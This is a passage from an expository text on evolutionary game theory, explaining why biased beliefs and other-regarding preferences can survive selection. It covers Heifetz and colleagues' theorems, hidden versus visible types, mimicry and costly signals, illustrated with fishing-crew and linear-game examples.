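Helmut Bester and Güth had already studied this game, but allowed only types between 0 and 1. They found altruism stable for negative b and selfishness stable for positive b. Selfishness won in the second case because their model left out the spiteful types that would have displaced it. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters once it can enter. Heifetz and colleagues add that selection leads to −b/(2 + b) from any starting mix with the full range of types, if b lies strictly between −1/2 and 2/5 and is not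 zero. Their convergence proof does not reach b = 1/2 or b = −1/2, but the formula still gives the evolutionarily stable type there, which allows a comparison with the optimists:

| What can vary among agents | Surviving type, b = 1/2 | Action | Payoff | Surviving type, b = −1/2 | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all are realists) | 0 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
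| Belief about α | 0.053 | 0.421 | 0.155 | 0.091 | 0.727 | 0.463 |
| Concern for the rival | −0.200 | 0.417 | 0.156 | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.469 |

An agent with a concern of −0.2 will give up one unit of its own payoff if its rival loses more than five as a result, while an agent with a concern of 0.333 will do so if its rival gains more than three. Spite lowers the population's payoffs and altruism raises them. *Comparative Statics of Altruism and Spite* (2012) shows more generally that if all members of a group care about one another to the same degree and the group's equilibrium is stable, more altruism never lowers the group's total payoff.

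The game alone therefore does not determine which distortion evolves. With b = 1/2, members of a population that varies only in its beliefs come to overrate their own efforts and choose 0.421, while members of a population that varies only in its feelings towards others become spiteful and choose 0.417. Realists would choose 0.4. The two distorted choices are so close that someone who saw only the actions in this game would find it very hard to tell which distortion had evolved.

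## Why does the result hold in almost every game, and where does it fail?

In the linear example, selection removes accurate maximisers whether agents differ in their beliefs or in their feelings towards others. Heifetz and colleagues prove that some degree of almost every kind of distortion also benefits the agent in almost every other game with smoothly variable actions. Their proof starts from a short calculation that also helps to locate the exceptions.

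### Two definitions

Players i and j each choose an action, which may be a single number or a list of numbers, such as a price and an advertising budget. Their material payoffs πᵢ and πⱼ can be any smooth (three times continuously differentiable) functions, and the two players need not be alike. Each maximises a perceived payoff U = π + B, as before. The players come from two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, each of which starts with every possible type.

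A disposition is unilaterally beneficial for player i if at least one biased type does better against an unbiased opponent than an unbiased player would, that is, if f(τᵢ, 0) > f(0, 0) for some τᵢ ≠ 0.

Dispositions become asymptotically extinct if, in both populations, the share of agents outside any small interval around τ = 0 shrinks towards zero over time. We would expect this outcome from the argument about competition.

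### A slight bias has almost no direct cost

Suppose that player j is unbiased and player i acquires a very small bias. Player i's material payoff changes at the rate

df/dτᵢ = (∂πᵢ/∂xᵢ)(dx̂ᵢ/dτᵢ) + (∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ)(dx̂ⱼ/dτᵢ).

The first term is the direct effect of i's own altered action, and the second is the indirect effect of j's altered reply. Before it acquired the bias, player i was choosing the action that maximised πᵢ. At a maximum inside the range of possible actions the slope is zero, so ∂πᵢ/∂xᵢ = 0 and the direct effect vanishes. What remains is

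df/dτᵢ = (∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ)(dx̂ⱼ/dτᵢ),

the effect of the opponent's action on player i, multiplied by the change in the opponent's action.

A small bias with the same sign as this product raises i's payoff. If the product is exactly zero, it doesn't determine whether a small bias would raise the payoff.

When each action is a single number, differentiating both players' equilibrium conditions shows how far the opponent moves:

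dx̂ⱼ/dτᵢ = (∂²πⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)(∂²Bᵢ/∂xᵢ∂τᵢ)/D.

Here D is calculated from the second derivatives of the payoffs, and it is nonzero in all but exceptional games. The indirect effect is therefore zero only if j's action does not affect i's payoff, i's action does not alter j's incentives, or the disposition does not alter i's incentives. The same three effects determined whether optimism or pessimism survived. In the linear example, Heifetz and colleagues find that the indirect effect raises earnings at a rate of αb²/[(2 + b)²(2 − b)] per unit of bias, which is zero only if b is zero. With α = 1 and b = 1/2 the rate is 0.027, so a bias of 0.01 indirectly adds nearly 0.0003 to earnings, and the direct loss is about a tenth as large.

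Güth and Peleg (2001), in *When will payoff maximization survive?*, had already derived this condition for symmetric games. They found that payoff maximisation can be evolutionarily stable only if an agent's success does not depend on what the other agent does, or if its own type does not influence what the other agent does. Two monopolists in separate markets meet the first requirement. So do sellers in a competitive market, where no single competitor can affect anyone else's success. This objection therefore does not apply to the old argument for profit maximisation in the setting where economists most often used it.

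### Why an exact zero is exceptional

Güth and Peleg did not ask how common it is for a slight bias to have exactly zero effect on a player's payoff through the opponent's response. Heifetz and colleagues show that such cases are rare, because slight changes to the game make the effect nonzero.

In some games, the indirect effect is zero because j's action happens not to affect i's payoff at equilibrium. Suppose a small term p·xⱼ is added to i's material payoff in such a game. Player i does not control xⱼ, so its incentives stay the same, and so do j's. The equilibrium does not move, but j's action now affects i's payoff at the rate p, so the indirect effect is zero only if p is exactly zero.

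A similar step deals with the other two cases. Adding q·xᵢxⱼ to j's payoff makes j's incentives depend on i's action, and adding vτᵢxᵢ to the disposition makes the disposition affect which action i prefers. When actions are lists of numbers, i's gains from one part of j's reply could cancel its losses from another, but separately varying how each part affects i removes this cancellation too.

The first theorem concerns families of games and dispositions that a finite list of numbers can describe, as α and b describe the linear games. The family must be rich enough to contain all these small changes. Theorem 1 then has two parts, which hold for every combination of game and disposition in the family except a set of measure zero:

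1. Each player's disposition is unilaterally beneficial.
2. The dispositions do not become asymptotically extinct under any payoff-monotonic selection whose growth rates are bounded and respond smoothly to changes in the population.

A set of measure zero has no length, area or volume, depending on how many numbers describe the family. For example, the single value b = 0 takes up no length in the interval from −1 to 1. The combinations for which the theorem holds also form an open set, so if it holds for one game, it holds for all games close enough to it. An analyst who measures the payoffs with a small enough error will still reach the right conclusion.

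The first part implies the second, that the two populations cannot both concentrate at zero bias. Suppose they did. An agent with the beneficial bias would then face almost only unbiased opponents and earn more than the unbiased agents in its own population. Its type would therefore grow faster than the unbiased type, which contradicts the supposition that its population concentrates at zero. Some agents of the biased type always remain, because bounded growth rates cannot eliminate a type completely in finite time.

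### All smooth games at once

Theorem 2 extends both conclusions to the set of all smooth payoff functions and dispositions. Describing a member of this set can take infinitely many numbers, so the set has infinitely many dimensions, and the ordinary idea of volume doesn't apply to it.

In the usual infinite-dimensional function spaces, a measure of volume that does not depend on location cannot distinguish small sets from large ones. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke explain why in *Prevalence*. A ball of radius r has room for infinitely many separate balls of radius r/4, all with the same volume. If the large ball has finite volume, the small ones must have volume zero. But countably many balls of radius r/4 cover the whole space, so it would have volume zero too. Unless the whole space has volume zero, then, every ball must have infinite volume.

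Mathematicians often used a topological substitute, under which a property is typical if it holds on an open and dense set. A dense set comes arbitrarily close to every point, but an open and dense set can be tiny. For example, suppose we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and put an open interval of length 0.005 around the first, 0.0025 around the second, and so on, halving the length each time. The intervals come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, but their total length is at most 0.01.

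Hunt and colleagues therefore test a set with a probe that has finitely many dimensions, such as a line or a plane. The set is shy if it takes up no length, area or volume on the probe, wherever one places the probe in the larger space. (The full definition also allows other ways of spreading probability over a probe.) The complement of a shy set is prevalent. In spaces with finitely many dimensions, a set is shy exactly when its measure is zero.

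The functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose average value is zero form a shy set. If we add a constant c to any function on the interval, the average of the new function is zero for exactly one value of c, and a single value has no length on the line of possible constants. Almost every function therefore has a nonzero average.

Heifetz and colleagues use the small changes from Theorem 1 as their probe. If each player's action is a single number, the probe has eight dimensions, three for changes to each player's payoff and one for changes to each disposition. For any smooth game and pair of dispositions, almost every change in the probe produces a combination in which a bias is advantageous. Both parts of the theorem therefore hold on an open and prevalent set of combinations.

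### Hiring someone with other aims

The calculation does not depend on where the distorted payoff comes from. The owner of a fishing boat could hire a captain who likes long hours, or write a contract that rewards long hours. Economists call this strategic delegation, and researchers had shown in particular models that it can benefit the player who delegates. Heifetz and colleagues point out that, by their first theorem, a player in almost every game gains by delegating its decisions to someone with suitably different preferences, provided that the opponent knows about it and has no such delegate.

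In the fishing example, an owner gains by hiring a captain who overrates the catch per hour by 3 kilos, just as the optimistic crew gained from the same bias. But if both owners choose their captains this way, the best bias for each captain falls to 2.4 kilos. Both crews then fish 4.8 hours, and each lands 11.5 kilos instead of 16.

As Güth and Peleg point out, delegation requires an owner who understands the whole game, whereas indirect evolution does not.

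### What the theorems leave open

A disposition counts as beneficial if some degree of it is beneficial. Heifetz and colleagues give the example of concern for a rival's payoff, which can be altruistic or spiteful. Whenever a small amount of one helps, a small amount of the other does harm. The theorems apply to a taste for status as much as to overconfidence, because they are not specific to any one disposition.

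The two theorems also set no lower limit on the size of the bias or of the gain. If the indirect effect is close to zero, only a very small bias may be beneficial, as in the linear example when nine in ten interactions are solitary. A population whose biases averaged a thousandth of a per cent would be consistent with both theorems.

The theorems rule out only the extinction of biases, in which both populations concentrate at zero bias. Unbiased agents might remain as part of a mixed population, or even come to dominate one population while the other stays biased. The mix might also keep changing without settling. The stronger conclusion for the linear example, that the whole population converges to one positive bias, required the separate argument about dominated types.

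### Where the calculation does not apply

The direct effect vanishes because a realist's action lies strictly inside the range of possible actions. Suppose instead that a rule limits the fishing crews to three hours of work. Both would like to fish longer, so both stop at three hours. A crew that overrates the catch per hour still fishes three hours, and so does one that underrates it by less than 3 kilos. These types all earn the same, so selection doesn't favor any of them over the others.

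Games with a finite number of actions raise a similar difficulty. In the bargaining game with 10 euros, a desire to retaliate made no difference until it was worth more than 2 euros. We therefore learn little about such games from small changes and have to compare all the types directly. Heifetz and colleagues note that distortions can survive in some of these games too.

Infinitely repeated games and games with incomplete information usually have many equilibria close together. In a repeated game, for example, patient players can sustain many different outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. When one player acquires a slight bias, nothing determines which nearby equilibrium the players will move to, and whether the bias benefits that player can depend on which one they reach. Heifetz and colleagues regard this as a failure of prediction, because their argument would still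 apply if one knew how the equilibrium moved. But the problem prevents them from extending the theorems to players who observe each other's types imperfectly, and they treat noisy observation only in the linear example.

Some smooth games have no equilibrium of the kind the theorems require, for instance because each player would always prefer to do a little more. As first stated, the theorems hold for these games only because there is no equilibrium that could violate the conclusions. Heifetz and colleagues avoid this problem with a second version of Theorem 2, which covers only games that have such equilibria and in which each equilibrium is isolated from the others. The result still holds for almost all of these games.

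The result also assumes that a bias does not itself reduce fitness. Güth and Peleg think this is unlikely in most situations, because emotions such as anger affect the body, and producing adrenaline reduces fitness. The calculation would then need a third term for this loss. If the loss grew with the square of the bias, a small bias would still be profitable. But in the linear example with b = 1/2, a loss of more than 0.027 per unit of bias would make every bias unprofitable against a realist.

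### Opposed and shared interests

The equation also implies exceptions in two familiar kinds of game, though these are inferences that Heifetz and colleagues do not state.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so πⱼ = −πᵢ. At an interior equilibrium, player j chooses xⱼ to maximise its own payoff, so ∂πⱼ/∂xⱼ = 0, and therefore ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ = 0 as well. A small change in j's action has no first-order effect on i's payoff, so the indirect effect vanishes however strongly j reacts.

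In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same amount, so πⱼ = πᵢ, and ∂πⱼ/∂xⱼ = 0 again implies ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ = 0. The opponent's action is already locally best for player i, so a slight bias cannot induce a more helpful reply.

A zero slope does not by itself show that biases are harmful, because a larger bias might still benefit a player. A separate argument rules this out for zero-sum games with a saddle point, which is a pair of actions x* and y* at which neither player can gain by changing only their own action. Let v be the amount player i wins at the saddle point. If j plays y*, i wins at most v, whatever action i takes.

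Now give player i any bias at all, and let j be unbiased. In the resulting equilibrium i plays some action x̂, and j plays its best reply ŷ, which holds i's winnings as low as possible. Player j could have played y* instead, so

πᵢ(x̂, ŷ) ≤ πᵢ(x̂, y*) ≤ v.

The biased player therefore wins no more than v, the amount an unbiased player would have won. This holds for biases of any size, and the proof doesn't use calculus. Schelling's obstinate buyer gained because the seller preferred a poor deal to none. In a zero-sum game, however, no outcome is bad for both sides, so a commitment gives the opponent no reason to yield.

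The argument shows only that an unbiased player does at least as well as a biased replacement when the opponent is unbiased. Suppose that i wins −x² + 2xy + y² from j, where x is i's action and y is j's. The saddle point is at x = y = 0, where i wins nothing. If i adds τx to its perceived payoff, its winnings against an unbiased j are −τ²/8, a loss for every bias. But if j adds y to its own perceived payoff, an unbiased i wins 1/8, while an i with τ = −1 wins 1/4. One player's bias can thus make a bias advantageous for the other. A population of unbiased players can resist invasion by biased ones in this game, but this does not establish that selection would make a biased population unbiased.

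In a common-payoff game, no bias can help if the players are already at the joint maximum, because no outcome pays either of them more. In the linear example with α = 1 and b = 1/2, if each agent receives the sum of both agents' earnings, two realists choose 0.333 each and each receives 0.3333. If one of them overestimates the return to its own action by 0.053, each receives 0.3324. This is the same bias that survived when each agent kept its own earnings.

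However, players with common interests do not always reach the best outcome. Two colleagues may both use an old format because neither gains by switching alone. If one is attached enough to a better format to switch anyway, the other may follow, and both gain. A small attachment would change nothing, so a large bias can help even when the slope is zero.

### What "almost every" is worth

According to *Genericity with Infinitely Many Parameters* (Anderson and Zame, 2001), economists use this kind of analysis to show that a desirable property holds in typical situations and fails only in "knife-edge" ones. Zero-sum games and common-payoff games are both knife-edge cases because each class forms a proper subspace of the space of all smooth games, and Hunt and colleagues show that every proper subspace is shy. The theorems are therefore correct even though, in both classes, their conclusion fails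 at every interior equilibrium that a large bias cannot improve on.

But people do not draw their games at random from the space of smooth functions. The rules of chess and poker make one side's gain the other's loss, and partners who agree to share all their profits give themselves a common payoff. Stinchcombe (2002), in *Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics*, warns that genericity analyses can be "wrong-headed" for this reason. He imagines a statistical method that works only if a population's mean equals its standard deviation. Among all pairs of positive numbers, equal pairs are negligible, so the method generically fails. But this conclusion is no use to someone whose data come from a process that makes the two equal.

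The choice of the surrounding family can reverse a result. Earlier economists considered models with a fixed, finite number of possible kinds of bidder. They showed that a seller who does not know what bidders would pay can generically design an auction that captures the bidders' entire gain. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, instead considered families that contain every mixture of any two of their models. In these families, capturing the entire gain is generically impossible if at least one model lets bidders with the same beliefs about others differ in what they would pay.

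A prevalent set of games can still have probability zero. *The gap between probability and prevalence* (Stinchcombe, 2001) proves that for any probability distribution over a space with infinitely many dimensions, some shy set (the complement of a prevalent set) has probability one. The process that generates the games agents actually play could therefore, in principle, generate only exceptions to the result.

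Theorem 1 better supports the claim that an exceptional game has probability zero, provided the numbers that describe a game vary continuously and don't bunch at particular values. But the family of games must allow each player's payoff to vary separately. Zero-sum games don't allow this, because anything added to one player's payoff must be subtracted from the other's.

Games can also lie close to an exception. Suppose that each agent really receives its own earnings plus a fraction w of the other's. If w = 1 they have a common payoff, and if w = −1 only the difference between their earnings counts, which makes the game zero-sum. At an interior equilibrium, j's first-order condition implies that j's action affects what i receives at the rate

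(1 − w²)(∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ).

Between −1 and 1, this factor is zero only at the two end points. But with α = 1, b = 1/2 and w = 0.9, the best bias raises an agent's payoff against a realist by only 0.025 per cent, compared with 0.45 per cent when w = 0. The theorem holds in both cases, but selection in favour of the bias is far weaker when w = 0.9.

Symmetry can also produce an exception. Two firms might compete for a market worth 1, with each firm's share equal to its own advertising divided by the total. Each also pays for its advertising, so the game is not zero-sum, and each firm's advertising hurts the other. If both pay 1 per unit, both spend 0.25 and earn 0.25. Because the firms are equal and dividing a fixed prize, a small increase by one doesn't change the other's marginal gain from advertising. The other's best level of spending stays the same, and the indirect effect again vanishes. Against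 an accurate rival, a firm that thinks advertising costs 0.8 per unit when it costs 1 earns 0.247, and no other mistake about its own cost would earn it more than 0.25.

Now suppose one firm's true cost is 0.8 and its rival's is 1. If both perceive their costs accurately, the low-cost firm earns 0.309 and the high-cost firm 0.198. The low-cost firm could raise its earnings to 0.313 by underrating its own cost by 0.2, because the rival would respond by advertising less. The high-cost firm could raise its earnings to 0.200 by overrating its own cost by 0.2, because it would then advertise less, and the low-cost firm would respond by advertising less too. Firms are rarely exactly equal, so some bias would nearly always raise a firm's earnings in this market. But if the costs are 0.99 and 1, the low-cost firm's best bias raises its earnings by less than 0.003 per cent.

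## What happens when nobody can see the bias?

The fishing crew that overestimated the hourly catch by 2 kilos gained from its bias only because its rival knew about it and cut its own hours. Now suppose that crews from a large fleet meet at random and cannot tell each other's types. Nearly all of them are accurate, so each crew expects its rival to fish four hours. An optimistic crew then fishes five hours while its rival stays at four. The bias no longer has the indirect effect of reducing the rival's hours, so the optimistic crew lands 15 kilos instead of the 16 it would land if it were accurate.

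### The price of a hidden bias

The linear example shows how large this cost is. When types are hidden, an agent's opponents act in the same way whatever its own type is, and only their average action x̄ affects its average earnings. Write A for α − b·x̄. A realist chooses A/2 and earns A²/4. An agent of type τ chooses (A + τ)/2 and earns

(A + τ)(A − τ)/4 = (A² − τ²)/4.

A hidden bias therefore lowers an agent's payoff by τ²/4, whether it is optimism or pessimism and whatever types the other agents have. An agent with a smaller bias always earns more than one with a larger bias, so selection pushes the population towards realism.

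The same reasoning applies well beyond linear payoffs. A realist who knows how often opponents choose each action will pick the action with the highest average material payoff. No other type can do better, and a biased type can do as well only if it chooses an equally good action.

*Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (Ely and Yilankaya, 1997) models a population whose members are randomly matched to play a game. Each individual acts on its own preferences, and selection favors those whose actions earn higher material payoffs. The paper concludes that play in the population as a whole must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) reaches the same conclusion for stable outcomes when preferences are hidden.

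This conclusion is about how the population behaves, so odd preferences can persist if they don't lead to worse actions. In the 10-euro bargaining game, for example, a majority of unrecognised retaliators lost nothing as long as every proposer offered an even split.

With weak additional assumptions about selection, Ely and Yilankaya narrow the outcome to perfect equilibria, which remain reasonable when players occasionally make mistakes. The even split backed by retaliators is not a perfect equilibrium, because retaliators lower their own payoffs when they punish low offers made by mistake.

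### Large populations and random partners

In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) compared visible and hidden types in a society divided into subgroups whose members interact. When types are visible, individualistic preferences, which concern only one's own material payoff, can be unstable against preferences that also take account of other people's payoffs. An earlier draft of the paper adds that this instability may be global if the subgroups are large enough.

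Ok and Vega-Redondo find that when types are hidden, individualistic preferences are globally stable in a large set of environments, so the population returns to them even after a large disturbance. In essentially any standard environment, these preferences are at least locally stable, so the population returns to them after a small disturbance. Both results require a large number of subgroups.

The fishing example suggests why population size matters. If the whole population is two crews on one lake, and the biased crew fishes five hours while the accurate one fishes four, they land 15 and 12 kilos. The bias reduces the biased crew's catch by one kilo and its rival's by four, so selection favours the biased type. With two lakes and four crews, one of them biased, the three accurate crews average 14.7 kilos, still less than the biased crew's 15. With three lakes, the accurate crews average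 15.2 kilos, and the biased crew falls behind.

A milder bias can still put a crew ahead on three lakes, but the largest bias that does so shrinks as the number of lakes grows. With 100 lakes, a biased crew loses its advantage if it overfishes by much more than a minute. The advantage comes from harming a rival that makes up a noticeable part of the competition, and the rival doesn't have to know or respond to anything.

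Random meeting is just as important. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) assume that preferences are hidden but matching is assortative, so agents of the same type meet more often than they would by chance. They find that pure selfishness is then no longer stable. The stable preferences combine selfishness with a form of morality, in which an individual does what would give the best payoff if everybody else did the same.

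The linear example with α = 1 and b = 1/2 shows how this can happen. Realists each choose 0.4 and earn 0.16. Suppose a rare pessimist chooses 0.38 and meets its own type a quarter of the time. It earns 0.1596 against a realist and 0.1634 against another pessimist, for an average of 0.16055. It does slightly better than the realists, even though nobody can see its type, because it often meets partners who show the same restraint.

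In this game, selection favours optimism when types are visible, but pessimism when types are hidden and matching is assortative. Assortative matching may well occur among relatives who deal mostly with each other, or neighbours who have learned from the same people. Selection therefore removes hidden biases in large populations with random matching, but may not remove them under other conditions.

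### When only some meetings reveal a type

Most agents presumably know something about some of the people they deal with. Heifetz and colleagues therefore assume that types are hidden in a share ρ of meetings and visible in the rest. They also assume that everyone knows how common each type is.

The surviving bias balances the gain in visible meetings against the cost in hidden ones. If an agent's type rises slightly, its earnings in a visible meeting change at the rate (b²x̂ − 2τ)/(4 − b²), where x̂ is its action. In a hidden meeting they change at the rate −τ/2. The two effects offset each other when

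(1 − ρ)(b²x̂ − 2τ)/(4 − b²) = ρτ/2.

When everybody has the same type, x̂ is (α + τ)/(2 + b). Substituting this and solving for τ gives the same formula as for agents who spend a share ρ of their time on solitary tasks:

τ*(ρ) = 2(1 − ρ)b²α/(8 + 4b − 2b² − ρb³).

The two cases agree because the bias lowers the agent's payoff by the same amount in both. An agent that works alone for a payoff of (α − x)x chooses (α + τ)/2 and earns (α² − τ²)/4, which is again τ²/4 less than it would earn without the bias. The surviving bias therefore depends on how often an agent deals with someone who both knows its type and can respond to it. If half of its tasks are solitary and types are hidden in half of its meetings, this happens a quarter of the time. With α = 1 and b = 1/2, the surviving bias is then 0.013.

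A bias that survives in theory may still bring very little advantage. For α = 1 and b = 1/2, the values are:

| Share of meetings with hidden types | Surviving bias | Its advantage in a population of realists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.45% |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.11% |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0 | none |

The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of meetings in which types are visible, but its advantage shrinks with the square of that share. When types are visible in one meeting in ten, the bias is about a tenth as large as with full visibility, and the advantage is about a hundredth. If types multiply in proportion to their earnings, optimists that start at 1 per cent of the population would need about 1,000 generations to reach half of it with full visibility. With visibility in one meeting in ten, they would need about 100,000 generations, and hardly any environment stays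 the same for that long.

Heifetz and colleagues nevertheless prove that the population converges to τ*(ρ) from any starting mix that includes the full range of types. Their earlier proof, which eliminated dominated types round by round, does not apply directly because agents in hidden meetings respond to the population's average type, which shifts during selection. In the new proof, they therefore track the average as well. Once the most extreme types have become rare, the average must lie close to the range of the remaining types, and this narrower range of possible averages allows the next round of elimination.

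### When everyone gets a blurred view

An opponent might form a rough impression of an agent's type, rather than seeing it perfectly or not at all. Heifetz and colleagues model this impression as a signal equal to the agent's true type plus a random error between −r and r. After seeing the signals, both agents update their beliefs and play an equilibrium given those beliefs.

In the linear example, biases still do not die out. Suppose r is 0.1 and all errors within the limits are equally likely. A realist's signals lie between −0.1 and 0.1, while those of an optimist with τ = 0.05 lie between −0.05 and 0.15. A quarter of the optimist's signals are therefore above 0.1, where no realist's signal can fall. Even if almost everyone in the population is a realist, opponents who see such a signal will know they face an optimist and will adjust.

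In a working paper, Heifetz and colleagues also showed that with this kind of blurring, the population converges to the same bias as under perfect visibility if the initial types lie within a large enough bounded interval. Hiding types in some meetings, by contrast, does reduce the surviving bias.

This result depends on the error having a limit. If errors followed a bell curve, any signal could come from a realist. In a population with hardly any optimists, a sensible opponent would then attribute even a striking signal to error and leave its action unchanged, so the bias would hurt the optimist without bringing any benefit. Errors in judging other people's confidence or temper seldom have a sharp limit, so the bounded case gives only modest support to the idea that biases survive when they are hard to see.

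This example does not have the multiple equilibria that rule out a general theorem for imperfect observation. Heifetz and colleagues expect similar results in other games that have a single equilibrium when the population is close to unbiased.

### Why not look biased and act on the truth?

When biases are visible, a realist can gain by imitating an optimist. In the linear example with α = 1 and b = 1/2, a realist that could pass for an optimist with τ = 0.053 would induce its opponent to choose 0.393 instead of 0.4. The realist's best reply would be 0.402, and it would earn 0.1614, while a true optimist earns 0.1607. It could earn 0.188 by pretending to believe that α is 2. But if such mimics spread, opponents would have no reason to respond to apparent optimism, and true optimists would lose their advantage too.

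Acemoglu and Yildiz (2001), in *Evolution of Perceptions and Play*, make a related objection that does not require a false display. Models of biased perception assume that agents always do what seems best to them, which Acemoglu and Yildiz call subjective rationality. They argue that there is no reason to expect selection to produce subjective rationality in agents with false beliefs. If a population has come to prefer a deadly option to a safe one, for example, those who fail to do what they think best will survive.

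In their main example, two players each have two actions. The first number in each cell is player 1's material payoff, and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Player 1 earns one unit more from bottom than from top, whatever player 2 does. An accurate player 1 therefore plays bottom, player 2 replies with left, and both earn 1. Now suppose player 1 overrates top by 2 units and player 2 can see this. Player 1 plays top, player 2 replies with right, and both earn 2. In this case, the misperception works like the bet of Schelling's buyer.

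Acemoglu and Yildiz then introduce a mutant that has the same visible misperception but plays bottom anyway. Player 2 sees the misperception, expects top and plays right, so the mutant earns 3. These mutants spread until player 2 does better by playing left when it sees the misperception. Both players then earn 1 again, as they would if player 1 had been accurate.

The misperception need not disappear. An agent that overrates top but acts against its own judgement earns as much as one that sees the payoffs correctly and acts on them. In a neutrally stable outcome, entrants may do as well as the residents but no better. Acemoglu and Yildiz prove that in any such outcome, agents act as if they shared the same beliefs and maximised their material payoffs given the information they have. They may still report biased beliefs in interviews and experiments, so the confidence entrepreneurs express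 to interviewers does not by itself show that they act on it.

Heifetz and colleagues summarise this objection by saying that opponents would ignore a disposition if announcing it were cheap talk, meaning a message that has no direct effect on payoffs. In Acemoglu and Yildiz's account, perceptions differ from cheap talk because they limit what an agent can do. An agent that perceives two situations as identical has to act the same way in both.

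This restriction leads to their one exception. Suppose two players each earn 3 by cooperating. If player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns w, which is 0 or 5 with equal probability, and player 2 loses 5. Player 2 can also play safe, and then player 1 earns at most 0. If both know when w is 5, player 1 will defect whenever it is, so player 2 plays safe and both earn nothing. But if both always perceive w as 2.5, player 1 has no reason to defect, and they can cooperate every time.

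A mutant that always defects earns only 2.5 on average. A mutant that can tell the two situations apart must perceive them differently, and its partner can see that. The partner will then play safe in at least one of the situations, so this mutant also averages at most 2.5. Shared ignorance can therefore survive where a one-sided false belief would lose its effect. The exception depends on perceptions being perfectly visible, and Acemoglu and Yildiz do not obtain it when perceptions are hidden.

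Their general objection depends on how easily selection can change agents' actions without changing their beliefs. In the linear example this would be simple, because an agent that overrates α by 0.053 only has to choose 0.027 less than seems best to it. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* likewise criticises models of this type for artificially restricting agents to always play an equilibrium under their subjective preferences.

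### Signs that are costly to fake

Heifetz and colleagues take up a possible answer to mimicry from Robert Frank's work on emotions. A blush after a lie comes from an automatic physical reaction. A mutant with conscious control over such reactions could lie undetected, but it would also react more slowly to predators and enemies. The less automatic its reactions were, the greater this disadvantage would be.

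Heifetz and colleagues represent this idea in the linear example by giving each agent a true bias τ and a displayed bias m. Both evolve, but opponents see only m. A display that differs from the truth reduces fitness by c(τ − m)², where a larger c means a larger penalty for deception. With c = 1, for example, overstating one's bias by 0.1 reduces fitness by 0.01.

An agent's true bias no longer affects its opponent's behaviour once the display is fixed, so the bias costs τ²/4, as any hidden bias does. But reducing the true bias widens the gap between truth and display. The sum of the two costs is lowest when

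τ = 4c·m/(1 + 4c).

Selection on the display then leads the whole population to

m* = 2(1 + 4c)b²α/[2(4 + 2b − b²)(1 + 4c) − b³].

For α = 1 and b = 1/2, this gives:

| Cost of deception, c | Displayed bias | True bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.051 |

Players display almost the same amount of bias whatever the penalty for deception, as long as there is one, and the size of the penalty affects how much of that bias is real. Everyone exaggerates, but nobody is deceived, because opponents know how much true bias usually lies behind a given display. When the penalty is small, opponents discount the display heavily and barely change their actions.

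The model also clarifies the disagreement with Acemoglu and Yildiz. We can interpret m as an agent's visible belief and τ as the bias that actually guides its action. Their mutant then corresponds to c = 0, where belief and action can separate without penalty and no effective bias survives. Perfectly visible dispositions correspond to an infinitely large c. Frank's argument gives a reason to think that c is above zero for emotions such as anger or shame, but it gives no estimate of its size. The argument also seems weaker for beliefs about one's own skill or the return to one's effort, which need not produce any physical sign.

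### Learning from what a rival does

An opponent may not need facial cues to respond to a biased player. A rival crew can respond to long fishing hours without knowing whether the other crew overrates the catch or enjoys being on the water. Heifetz and colleagues therefore expect that partners who respond to each other's last action will reach equilibrium, even if their types are hidden at first. They argue that if learning is faster than evolution, assuming equilibrium play "may not be wildly inaccurate".

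To see how much contact this requires, suppose that an accurate crew and one that overestimates the catch by 2 kilos an hour fish the same lake every day. On the first day, each expects the other to fish for four hours. After that, each responds to how long the other fished the day before.

| Day | Optimist's hours | Rival's hours | Optimist's catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
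| 3 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 3.375 | 17.7 |

The optimist ends the first day a kilo behind an accurate crew but is ahead in total after two days. A crew that overrates the catch by 4 kilos ends the first day 4 kilos behind and needs four days to get ahead. Repeated contact can therefore take the place of visible types, and a few meetings may be enough.

However, the crews have to keep facing the same rival. If they change lakes every morning, each crew learns only the fleet's average fishing time. A single optimist has almost no effect on that average, so however quickly crews learn, its rivals keep fishing four hours and it loses a kilo every day. Reputation could help the optimist if crews heard how long their new rival had fished elsewhere.

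Learning from play offers some protection against mimics. A crew that looks optimistic but fishes four hours gives its rival no reason to cut back, because the rival responds to the hours themselves. But an accurate crew that knows its rival responds to yesterday's hours can deliberately fish six hours every day, landing only 12 kilos on the first day and 18 on each day after that. The optimist therefore has an advantage over accurate crews that treat each day separately, but not over a patient one that plans ahead.

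Repeated contact also gives the optimist evidence of its own mistake. Once the hours have settled, it expects to catch 5⅓ kilos an hour but catches only 3⅓. If its extra hours come from a false belief, the defence works only if the rival learns from the optimist's hours while the optimist learns nothing from its own catch. This problem doesn't arise for a crew that fishes long hours because it enjoys being on the water, since it has no false belief to correct.

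## What happens when any preference at all can enter?

Optimists win in the linear example, where agents differ only in how far they over- or underestimate the return to their own effort. An optimist there never meets, for example, an agent that copies whatever its opponent does. Similar limits on which agents can enter also explain why Bester and Güth found selfishness stable and why fair responders survive in the bargaining game.

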